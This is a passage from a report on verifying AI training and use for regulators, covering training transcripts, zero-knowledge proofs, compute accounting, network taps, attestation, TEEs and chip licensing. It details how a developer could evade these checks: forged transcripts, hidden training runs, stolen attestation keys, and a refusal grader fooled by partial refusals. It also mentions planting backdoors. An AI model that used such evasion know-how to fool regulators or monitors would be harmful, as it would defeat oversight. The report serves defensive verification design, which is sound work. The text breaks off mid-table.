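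Rounding also makes it hard to check a run by repeating it. A rounded sum can depend on the order of the additions, which can vary even on the same machine. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences carry over. A verifier who repeated a whole run would probably end up with different weights even if the developer was honest.

### Training transcripts

Over a short stretch of training, the differences stay small. Jia and colleagues used this in 2021 for a method called *proof-of-learning*. The developer saves snapshots of the weights at intervals and records the data it used between them. The verifier picks a snapshot at random, repeats the training up to the next one, and accepts if the result is close enough to the developer's.

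Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea for governments in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Under his scheme, a developer keeps a *training transcript* of the data, code, settings and snapshots from a run. The chips log occasional hashes of the weights in their memory, and an inspector who finds a hash can demand the transcript of the run that produced it. The inspector would check the transcript by repeating part of the run. This requires the weights and the data, so it would be done on a trusted cluster, a set of computers that both sides guard so that little except the verdict can leave.

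A false transcript can pass such checks. Baker and colleagues explain that the verifier must establish that repeating the declared work gives the declared result, and also that the developer could not have produced the declaration without doing the work. For example, a developer could submit "training code" that reads finished weights disguised as data and copies them into the model. Rerunning this code gives exactly the declared result. A developer could also join the records of two different runs. Only the point where they join would be false, so a random sample would almost certainly miss it.

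Choi and colleagues proposed countermeasures in 2023. The starting weights and the order of the data must come from random numbers that the developer can't choose, so that it can't plan a sequence of data that leads to the weights it wants. The verifier also looks for abrupt jumps between snapshots, and checks that each snapshot performs unusually well on the data it was most recently trained on, as is normal during training. Baker and colleagues note that these methods have had only limited testing and that new attacks may emerge. A random data order is also impossible when a model generates its own data during training.

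### Hashes during the run, challenges afterwards

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to replace "close enough" with an exact match, and the trusted cluster with zero-knowledge proofs. Their design, published in June 2026, works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes one hash that fixes the initial weights, the dataset and a full description of a training step, including the order of every addition. It can also commit to a public ceiling on total operations. The verifier commits to a secret random number that will later determine which steps to check.
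2. The verifier picks some documents at random from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the description, which ties the description to software that runs on real machines.
3. The developer trains deterministically. The chips add numbers in the declared order, so repeating a step gives exactly the same result.
4. At every step, the chips hash six sets of intermediate numbers in each layer. The developer publishes the hashes in a chain where each entry depends on the one before, so changing an early entry would change every later one.
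5. Network taps, which are devices that record traffic between machines, hash what passes through the cables between servers.
6. After signing the last entry in the chain, the verifier reveals its random number. For each chosen step, the developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the work and proves that a random selection of the numbers is right.

The developer produces every record except those from the taps. Without taps, the developer could run a large training job and publish hashes for an invented smaller one. For example, if the developer's records give a number in a layer's output as 0.75 and that output travels to another server, the proof checks that the tap's record also has 0.75 in the matching place.

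The proofs follow the chip's rounding. Each one splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, then checks every multiplication, addition and rounding in order. This takes so much computation that the proof covers only 4,605 random entries of each matrix. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that this sample misses all of them is about 10^-20.

The proof of a step also adds that step's operations to a running total and shows that the total is still below the ceiling. The verifier can work out how many layers the model has and roughly how large it is, but the rest of its design stays secret.

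A developer could try to exceed the ceiling by training a larger model than it declared, but then the weights would not have the declared shape, and the first attempt to open one from the commitment would fail. If it trains for extra steps, the taps record more exchanges between servers than the chain has entries. If it uses twice the declared data, half of the steps contain documents missing from the committed dataset. Each random check of a step's input then has an even chance of finding one, so seven checks have about a 99% chance of catching the developer (1 − (1/2)^7). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only the compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000 per run.

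### How many checks are enough?

If a fraction f of the steps is false and the verifier checks k random steps, the chance of finding at least one false step is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

With 1% of steps false and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The length of the run makes almost no difference, so 300 checks work as well for a million steps as for 100,000. What matters is how much of the run is false:

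| Share of steps that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Cost at $14,000 per check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $0.4 million |
| 1% | 299 | $4.2 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $42 million |
| One step in a run of 100,000 | 95,000 | $1.3 billion |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one complete training step of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, would cost $14,000, assuming 1,024 graphics processors working for seven hours. They assume that the whole training run costs $100 million. Proving a single operation within a step would cost about $12, but would miss anything false elsewhere in the step. Their suggested budget of $326,000 pays for 10,000 of these small checks, 600 medium-sized ones and ten complete steps.

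Sampling suits compute limits because a developer has to falsify a large part of the run to gain much. It is weaker for rules about training data because a developer might need only a few steps to train in a backdoor (a hidden behavior triggered by a secret phrase). In a run of 100,000 steps, 300 checks would find one particular step only 0.3% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the developer cannot predict which steps will be checked. If the verifier's secret number leaks during training, the developer can run those steps honestly and cheat in all the others. Another assumption is that checking a false step always exposes it. If a check exposes a false step only 10% of the time, and 1% of steps are false, 300 checks have about a 26% chance of exposing at least one, instead of 95%.

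The developer must also have kept the data. One snapshot of Llama 3.1 405B's weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps would take 81,000 terabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest keeping only the last 100 steps, which take 81 terabytes. The verifier would then have to issue its challenges during training, before the developer deletes the snapshots. Alternatively, the developer could keep occasional snapshots and recompute the steps between them. If the developer can't produce the data for a chosen step, the verifier has to count that as a failure, because otherwise a cheating developer could avoid detection by deleting the incriminating files.

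Even an honest developer will fail some checks. Chips occasionally make errors that nobody notices, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 of these in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. If 1,000 errors each spoil one step out of 100,000, then 1% of the steps are false and 300 checks will find about three of them. A developer who deliberately falsified 1% of the steps would fail just as many. Nobody has yet developed a statistical test that can distinguish the two cases.

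### Projected costs and gaps in the design

The design would add about 2 to 10% to the cost of training, mostly because training has to be deterministic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s and found that determinism slowed training by 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for texts of 8,192. The hashing would add an estimated 0.5 to 1.5%, and the random challenges about a third of a percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take around 36 months, until mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special-purpose verification chips.

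These figures are projections. Nobody has built the complete system, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, not eight. Large-scale deterministic training is possible in principle, since Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models that way on Google's own chips, according to Baker and colleagues. It is harder on Nvidia's chips, because large runs often split single layers across the chips in a server, and the deterministic settings available for this cut communication speed between the chips by 64 to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that custom software could avoid most of this slowdown.

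Proving backpropagation is the riskiest part of the protocol. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it in a chip's own floating-point arithmetic for a full language model, even one with a million parameters. If a fundamental obstacle prevents this, the whole protocol will need a new design. Another unsolved problem is that the verifier does not know where in the tapped traffic to look for the 0.75, because Nvidia's communication software has no fixed, documented format for the data it sends.

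The design also leaves out much of current practice. It does not cover:

- mixture-of-experts models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2
- reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own scored attempts at a task
- runs spread over several data centres
- traffic between chips inside a server, where the taps record nothing

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe these as extensions and chose ordinary pre-training, the first and usually largest phase of training, because it is the simplest case. But two of the gaps, mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning, are increasingly important for the most capable models. Reinforcement learning is especially difficult because the model generates its own training data, so a proof would have to cover the inference that produced the data as well as the training.

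### Proofs about finished and fine-tuned models

Some systems with "training" in their names prove something easier. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as a proof of training, but the method proves how well a finished model performs. The developer commits to the model's weights, an auditor chooses texts, and the developer then proves the model's loss on those texts. As with a proven test score, committing to the weights first prevents the developer from adjusting the model to the texts.

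This makes the work of proving independent of how long the training took. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. These times are for separate operations on texts of 512 tokens, and Liang and colleagues did not time a complete proof. An earlier system, which proves the training itself, needed about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network.

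A performance proof cannot enforce a compute limit, because a developer who used ten times the permitted compute could produce the same kind of proof. But it can provide some evidence about the training data. An unusually low loss on a particular text suggests that the model has memorised it, so an auditor could test for forbidden documents without seeing the dataset.

Proofs of fine-tuning cover the training process, but only its last and smallest part. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small dataset. A popular method called LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, so there is less to prove. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, the first system to prove LoRA steps, takes about 250 seconds per step for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 1,000 steps would take almost three days on one chip.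 *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports a system that takes 17 to 31 seconds per step and adds counters to enforce quotas on how much data comes from each source. Both systems replace floating-point numbers with approximations.

Checking a random sample of the work is already a workable method for ordinary fine-tuning. A company that pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a secret model can't see whether the provider used the agreed data or did the work at all. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, built AFTUNE for this case. The system divides the work into blocks, such as four layers of the model over three training steps, and sends the customer hashes of the numbers at the edges of each block. The customer later picks blocks at random, and a trusted execution environment at the provider recomputes them. The environment only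 has to hold one block at a time, so the model can be much larger than the environment's memory.

AFTUNE allows small rounding differences, so it doesn't need deterministic training, and Jin and colleagues found that it slowed training only a little. But the customer has to trust the hardware, and a provider could make changes small enough to pass as rounding. The customer also has to take the starting model as given. If a developer trained that model with more compute than a rule allowed, even a perfect record of the fine-tuning would not reveal it.

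### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

A developer could pass every check on its declared run and use the same chips to train a second model in secret. Compute accounting is meant to prevent this by showing that the declared work took up all of the chips' available time.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40% of that speed, which is their *utilisation*. Thirty days have about 2.59 million seconds, so the chips perform

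10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (2.59 × 10^6) ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations,

which is just over the EU's threshold. If the company declares a run of this size and proves it, the chips had no time for anything else.

Now suppose the company declares a run of only 5.2 × 10^24 operations and says that utilisation was 20%. These figures are consistent, because chips at 20% utilisation need the full 30 days for a run of that size. But if utilisation was really 40%, the declared run took only 15 days. The company could have used the other 15 days to do 5.2 × 10^24 operations of a secret run. If it does this for two months, the secret run passes the threshold.

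The verifier can't simply look up the right figure. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They suggest ignoring the company's figure and assuming that it used its chips efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × best achievable utilisation).

The false declaration would then fail. If the best achievable utilisation is 40%, the declared run accounts for 3.6 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours, and the company has to explain the other half.

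An honest company may have the same difficulty. If the verifier assumes 50% and the company's engineers achieved only 40%, a truthful declaration of 1.04 × 10^25 operations leaves 1.44 million chip-hours unexplained. A dishonest company could use that time to run about 2.6 × 10^24 operations each month and reach the EU's threshold in four months. The verifier must therefore choose between tolerating a gap of this size and accusing companies whose software is merely slow. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such companies improve their software, although between rival states that would mean handing over technology.

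Chips use more power when they do more work, so an electricity meter might show that they did far more than the company declared. But training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later, because storing them would take longer. A company could pass off a secret run as this kind of work unless the rules limit how much recalculation is allowed. The power needed per operation also varies with the number format, the temperature and the chip's clock speed. Another option is to compare power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce, but nobody knows yet how easily a company could fake that pattern.

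Compute accounting, in which the verifier adds up chip-hours, also gives a company with a secret run a reason to overstate its declared work, whereas a compute limit alone gives companies a reason to understate their runs. The company could report the same job twice, pad its code with calculations that it never carries out, or declare a large number of customer requests whose answers it can predict with little compute. Random challenges would expose many invented results, because the published hashes would not match. A repeated job would pass because its results are correct, so the verifier has to search for duplicates separately.

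A full account must include everything else the chips do. For work such as physics simulations, the company could save the program's state at intervals and let the verifier repeat random stretches, or move the work to ordinary processors. For chatbots, the verifier could rerun a sample of requests, but someone would have to store what users typed. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of answering, so the main concern is privacy. They suggest deleting the data after a few days, letting large customers keep their own records and exempting small customers, though each exemption leaves more chip time that the verifier can't check.

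### What the cables can show

Servers sharing a secret training run must exchange data constantly, so network taps could help show that no such run took place. If a data centre's operator claims that its servers only answer customers' requests, the regular exchanges of a training run would contradict that claim.

The best place for a tap would be next to each chip, where it could record everything the chip sends and receives. Connections there carry terabytes a second and often use proprietary technology, so chip makers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware. Taps between servers record much less of what the chips do, but they are easier to install because the traffic is slower, around 100 gigabytes a second, and the connections follow more open standards. In either place, recording everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so a tap has to take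 samples or reduce the data to hashes. If the traffic is encrypted, the developer has to share the keys with a device that both sides trust.

Baker and colleagues describe interpreting the recordings as an unsolved problem. The verifier would have to show that the recorded data and instructions fit the declared program and rule out any other. They suggest an additional test in which the tap sends the machines enough random data to fill most of their memory, and the machines must send it back. Machines that return all of it can't have been holding a large secret model in that memory at the time.

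Taps between servers would miss work that stays inside one server. This matters little for a limit like the EU's, because a server with eight H100s would need about 99 years to perform 10^25 operations. But the same server could fine-tune a small model, or run a copy of a finished one, without sending anything through the tapped cables.

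## What does remote attestation prove, and whom must the verifier trust?

In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement of what software a machine has loaded. The software then runs at close to full speed, so attestation takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof. A verifier who has approved the software can rely on its results, but only if they trust the company that made the chip and believe that the owner hasn't physically tampered with the machine. The second condition is a problem for AI rules, because the owner is often the party being inspected.

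### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to run a secret model on a rented server with an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU). Cloud providers divide their servers into virtual machines, simulated computers that run separately on the same hardware. Normally the program that manages them, the hypervisor, can read everything in their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the main processor encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor doesn't have. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The GPU has its own protected memory, and the two chips encrypt the data they send each other.

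Before handing over the weights, the developer needs evidence that this protection is switched on. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the procedure for Nvidia's H100. It is the same for a single chip of the newer Blackwell generation, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. Together with the main processor's part, it runs as follows:

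1. In the factory, Nvidia burns a unique private key into the GPU and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Intel and AMD give their processors similar identities.
2. When the machine starts, the GPU checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware (the software that controls the device) before running it. It also hashes the firmware and mixes the result with its burned-in secret to make a second private key, the attestation key. The main processor hashes the software that the virtual machine starts with.
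3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a challenge. Without it, the operator could replay a report from last month, when the machine was still running approved software.
4. Both chips sign reports. The GPU's report contains 64 records with hashes of its firmware and settings. The processor's report contains the hash of the virtual machine, the challenge and a public key that the virtual machine has just created.
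5. The verifier follows the certificates up to the makers' root certificates. It uses its own copy of Nvidia's, because a compromised machine could supply a fake, and asks Nvidia's server whether it has revoked any certificate in the chain. Then it compares the hashes with lists of approved values and rejects the machine if one doesn't match.
6. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the key to the weights with the virtual machine's public key and sends it over. Only that virtual machine can decrypt it.

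Malware can't easily hide from remote attestation, because the machine records each program in a register before running it, and software can add to that register but not reset it. To add a program, the chip hashes the register's old value together with the new program's hash. If the approved sequence is A, B, C and a malicious program M runs after A, the register's next value depends on M. M can't later restore the value that A, B, C would have produced.

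### Several GPUs at once

Large models don't fit on one GPU. Llama 4 Maverick, the 400-billion-parameter model in the FlashProve tests, needs 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Older accounts describe confidential computing as limited to a single GPU, which would rule such models out. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) mentions this limit, and Gu and colleagues could use only one of the eight H100s in their server.

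The limit no longer holds. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two ways of putting eight GPUs into one confidential virtual machine. Hopper GPUs, the H100's generation, encrypt their traffic with the main processor but not with each other, so someone who tapped the links between GPUs could read the traffic on them. Blackwell GPUs encrypt those links too. Software support came later, and the notes for Nvidia's 580 driver list only single-GPU use for Blackwell. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports running models across eight Blackwell B200s with a later driver by June 2026. Those eight chips have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, which is enough for Maverick. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the encryption to a rack of 72 GPUs, according to VentureBeat.

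### The cost of protection

Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads on the same server with protection on and off. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports a similar comparison on B300s, a later Blackwell chip. Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential computing, published its own Blackwell measurements.

| Workload | Hardware | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
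| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | Eight B200s | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 | Four B200s | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving Qwen3.5-397B | B300 server | 1.0 to 7.5% | Nvidia |
| Serving Qwen3-8B with unmodified software | One B200 | 34 to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model | Eight B200s | 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture of experts | Eight B200s | 11% | Asad and Grunseid |
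| Training, several set-ups | Blackwell | 18 to 32% | Tinfoil |

The GPU calculates as fast as before, but sending data or commands from one protected chip to another takes longer. Each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. One popular serving program sends about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which adds more than 2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay. With bundling and a few other changes, Asad and Grunseid reduced the slowdown on one GPU to below 1%.

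Encrypted traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. It is heaviest while the model reads the prompt, so requests with short replies slow down most. With replies of 256 tokens, MiniMax-M2.7 ran 14% slower on eight GPUs. A regulator whose test has one-word answers should expect a slowdown of about that size.

All three sets of measurements come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing (Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai). But even the highest overheads they report are far smaller than those of proofs. An answer that costs $1 to compute would cost about $1.03 in a well-configured TEE. Adding a proof would raise that to between $42 and $96, based on the overheads of Sable and FlashProve.

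The comparison is less certain for training. A slowdown of 10 to 30% is far smaller than the estimated 500,000-fold overhead of proving a training run, but the tests covered only one server, and Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 2,000 servers of that size. In confidential mode, a network card can't read GPU memory directly, so traffic between servers has to go through the processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much this would slow a large run.

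### Testing a model that nobody may see

A regulator can use attestation to get a model's test score without receiving the model. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the test runs inside a TEE and involves the developer, an auditor and, later, the customers.

An auditor and the regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions. The auditor sends both to the TEE encrypted, and the developer sends the model's weights the same way. The program runs in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the TEE, and outputs one overall result. The TEE signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the program and the questions to this result and publishes it in a public log. When a customer later uses the model, it runs in another TEE, which stops if the hash of the weights doesn't match the one in the log.

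This approach hides the questions from the developer, unlike a zero-knowledge proof that the developer produces itself. But the developer doesn't see the test program either, so it has to rely on the sandbox and the small size of the result to protect its weights. A 15-digit score could leak about 50 bits of information about the weights. That is a tiny fraction of a model of many gigabytes, but a cautious developer would still insist on a rounded score.

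The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE that uses CPUs. Schnabl and colleagues tested it on 500 prompts each for general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the same model on an unprotected GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. The main reason was the use of CPUs, which cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens even without the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on confidential GPUs to cost about five times as much as ordinary GPU inference, but the Blackwell measurements suggest that it would now cost much less.

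To fit the model into the enclave, they also compressed its weights to 4 bits each. The compressed model got 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions right, compared with 58.9% for the original. The design includes a signed statement that the compressed model came from the original, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike on a dangerous request. With enough GPU memory, the auditor can test the original model.

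### PAL\*M and attested training

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach from test scores to most stages of a model's development and use. The system runs on an Intel processor with TDX and one H100. It can attest that a dataset went through a particular cleaning program, that a training run with particular data and settings produced a particular model, that fine-tuning turned one model into another, or that a model gave particular replies in a chat. Each signed report contains hashes of the inputs and outputs, so the weights and data can stay secret.

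The main technical problem was that training datasets are often too large for protected memory. They stay on an ordinary disk instead, where the operator could change a document after the system has hashed it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each document as it reads it. But training software reads documents in random order, and an ordinary chain of hashes would give a different result for each order.

The solution is to multiply the hashes together. Suppose three documents have the hashes 3, 5 and 4, and the system keeps the remainder after dividing by 11. The product is 60, so the remainder is 5, whatever order the hashes are multiplied in. If the operator replaces the last document with one whose hash is 6, the product is 90 and the remainder is 2. The real system divides by a prime with more than 600 digits. It also hashes each document together with its position in the dataset, so the operator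 can't pass off one document as another.

| Task | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| A chat session of 50 questions with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
| A single question to Llama-3.1-8B | 15 seconds | 43 seconds |

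These times are for datasets on disk, and both columns include the time added by confidential computing itself. When the training data fitted into protected memory, the extra time for GPT-2 fell to a few seconds. The single question took so long because the system first had to hash all the weights, which it needs to do only once per session. Signing the reports took about a second.

An attested training run could also help enforce a compute limit. The report fixes the model's design, the dataset and the training settings, which determine roughly how many operations the run needed. A developer who didn't want to reveal these details could have an agreed program inside the TEE calculate the total and output only "below 10^25". However, PAL\*M currently works with one GPU, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work. The verifier would also need compute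 accounting to rule out other runs.

### The right program can still be the wrong test

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) points out that a hash identifies a program but does not establish how it behaves. If the approved program has a flaw, attestation confirms that the machine loaded the flawed program.

Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse at least 95% of requests for help with weapons, and the test program counts every reply containing "I can't help" as a refusal. A model that answers "I can't help with every detail, but here are the main steps" would pass. The signature would be genuine and the hashes would match, but the score would not show how often the model refuses.

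Attestation also mostly describes how a machine started. If the test program mishandles an unusual input, an attacker may be able to take it over while it runs, and the launch hash will still match the approved one. Security experts need to check that nobody can hijack the program, and the rule's authors need to check that it measures what they care about, because the chip can't check either.

### Reproducible builds and public logs

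To check a program, people have to know which program a hash belongs to. Programmers write readable source code, and a compiler turns it into the file that the machine runs. Compilers often add details such as the date or the names of folders, so two people who compile the same source code can get files with different hashes. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone can download the source code, compile it and see whether the result has the hash in the attestation report.

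A public log helps expose a company that shows inspectors a clean version of its software but runs a different one for certain customers. The log's operator can add entries but can't secretly edit them, usually because they form a Merkle tree. Customers' software refuses to deal with any machine whose software hash isn't in the log. The company could still run a special version, but it would have to publish the hash where researchers could notice it and ask for the source code. Apple uses a similar approach for Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests on Apple's servers.

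This only helps if somebody reads the code, and large parts of the code aren't public. Gu and colleagues found that most of Nvidia's confidential computing software is either inside the chip or available only in compiled form. The verifier can confirm that a GPU runs the firmware Nvidia released, but not what that firmware does. Gu and colleagues also scanned about 4 million addresses through which a server can read an H100's control data. In confidential mode, 1,042 still returned values, and the researchers couldn't find out what some of these were for. Cloud providers can add closed layers as well. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft Azure used to run closed software between the hypervisor and its customers' confidential virtual machines.

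### Trusting the chip maker

Nvidia's root key is the root of trust for the whole procedure. Whoever controls it could sign a certificate for a program that imitates a GPU, and every later check would succeed. The verifier also depends on Nvidia for the lists of revoked certificates and approved firmware.

The verifier must also trust the maker of the main processor. For AMD, Asad and colleagues list four assumptions: that the factory built no back door into the chip, that AMD keeps its root keys safe, that the firmware on its security processor has no exploitable flaws, and that its servers issue genuine certificates. The third assumption has already failed once, when researchers used firmware flaws to extract the secret behind the signing keys of first-generation SEV-SNP chips, which allowed them to forge reports. A forged processor report is enough to defeat the GPU's protection as well,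 because the weights pass through the virtual machine on their way to the GPU.

Stolen keys do more damage in attestation than in older security features. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, compares attestation with secure boot, in which a device refuses to start unapproved software. Secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, whereas attestation needs a private key that nobody can read. A thief who reads the private key can sign a report for any software. The maker can revoke the key only after somebody notices the theft.

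A cloud customer may find these assumptions easy to accept. Without a TEE, the customer would have to trust the cloud provider, its staff and all of its management software. Trusting two chip makers is an improvement. A government checking a foreign rival may find the assumptions harder to accept, particularly if one of the chip makers is in the rival's country.

### When the prover owns the machine

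Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken the protections of deployed Intel and AMD systems, including Intel's SGX (an older type of TEE) and TDX, and AMD's SEV-SNP, in some cases with less than $1,000 of equipment. Intel and AMD have replied that their products are not meant to withstand such attacks, although AMD has since added a firmware check against one type.

Nvidia takes a similar position. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks" among the threats that its GPUs should resist and "sophisticated physical attacks" among those they need not. This is reasonable for cloud computing, because the companies that own the servers have little to gain from attacking their customers and could lose a great deal of business if they did.

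An AI developer under inspection, by contrast, may own the machine, have months to work on it and employ excellent engineers. If the rule blocks a model worth billions of dollars, the cost of the equipment would not deter it. A developer that extracted a single attestation key could report any test score it liked until someone revoked the key.

If the machine is in the developer's building, the weights are safe, but the developer might steal the test questions or forge the result. Moving it to the regulator's building would let the regulator trust the result but put the developer's weights at risk. Some AI companies may accept that risk for commercial reasons, since Nvidia has published a design for running secret models on hardware that the customer controls.

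### Guarded data centres and other replies

One answer is to put the machine where neither side can tamper with it. Baker and colleagues suggest a cluster that both sides guard. Rezabek and colleagues propose using a commercial data centre whose owner has no stake in the outcome, and have designed a way to prove that a machine is in such a data centre.

An ordinary attestation report shows what code a machine has loaded but not where the machine is. An operator could promise to use a reputable cloud but instead run the software at home on a machine with a tampered chip. Rezabek and colleagues therefore add a second signature from the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip in many servers that keeps its own record of how the server started. The data centre's owner certifies the TPMs in its buildings. The verifier then gets two reports, one with a signature that can be traced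 to Intel and another with a signature that can be traced to the data centre's owner.

The operator might combine a report from the tampered machine at home with a TPM report from a rented machine in the cloud. To prevent this, the software in the virtual machine checks that both reports describe the same startup on the same machine. Rezabek and colleagues built a version for Intel TDX on Google Cloud. It doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which records only the launch, not what the virtual machine loads later.

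The verifier now has to trust the data centre's owner as well as the chip makers. This is worthwhile if a small developer rents its machines from a large cloud provider. It doesn't help if the developer and the data centre's owner are the same company, as when Google trains its own models, because the company would be certifying itself.

Using several makers' chips reduces dependence on any one maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on different types of TEE and letting each party decide which result to believe. This makes a forged score less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose there are three types and an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each, independently of the others. The chance of breaking all three, and so forging every result, is 1 in 8,000. But the weights and questions are on all three machines, so the chance that at least one leaks them is about 14%.

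A TEE could also produce a zero-knowledge proof of the score while it runs the test. A developer who broke into the hardware could read the questions but couldn't fake the result, because the proof doesn't depend on the chip being secure. Current proof systems can't handle long agent tests, so for those the regulator would have only the chip's signature.

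## Can a chip show that it is licensed and where it is?

The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips. But the agency in charge, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has no reliable way to find out where a chip goes after its first export, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Burga's article in AI Frontiers, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, mentions a deal that took more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Remote attestation doesn't solve the problem because it covers a machine's software, not its location.

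A chip can give rough evidence of its location by answering a message quickly, and Nvidia already has software that uses this method. A chip that stops working without a valid licence, or that reports what work it has done, would need new hardware to withstand an owner who wants to cheat.

### Licences that run out

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described *offline licensing* in 2024. Under this scheme, a chip needs a signed, expiring licence to run at full speed. The scheme is "offline" because the owner can load the licence from a file, so the chip needs no internet connection. The think tank CNAS (2024) suggests putting a dedicated security module on the chip to check the licence, and notes that some companies already use hardware licences of this kind commercially. The procedure could run as follows:

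1. The factory writes the licensor's public key into the chip, where nobody can change it.
2. The chip generates a fresh random number, and the owner sends this to the licensor with the chip's serial number.
3. The licensor checks its records. If nobody has reported the chip stolen and the owner has followed the rules, the licensor signs a licence containing the serial number, the random number and an allowance.
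4. The chip checks the signature and starts counting down. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops.

The serial number ties the licence to one chip, and the random number stops the owner from loading the same licence twice.

The allowance could simply be a date, but then an owner could try to set the chip's clock back. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie that counts operations instead. An H100 doing 400 trillion useful operations a second for 90 days performs

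(4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

With an allowance of this size, a smuggler who got the chip just after a renewal could use it at full speed for three months, or at half speed for six. A smaller allowance would stop the smuggler sooner, but it would also give honest data centres less time to keep running if the licensor had an outage.

H100s already contain counters that track operations, and the RAND researchers suggested adding logic to stop the chip when the count reaches a maximum set by a licence. This is the cheapest approach, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined attacker, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Petrie's design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which can cut off a part the chip needs. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would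 use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, although no casing protects them.

Nobody has shown a working prototype of such a chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had the feature.

### Who can switch the chips off?

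Whoever signs the licences can stop every chip by refusing to renew them. CNAS suggests the signer could be the manufacturer or a regulator. An American company or agency could therefore have the power to shut down a foreign buyer's data centres.

One remedy is to make the chip require several signatures. Suppose there are five signatories: the chip's maker, the American government, the buyer's government and two other states. The number of required signatures determines who can block a licence and who can grant one improperly:

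| Signatures required, out of five | Refusals needed to stop renewals | Stolen keys needed to forge a licence |
|---|---|---|
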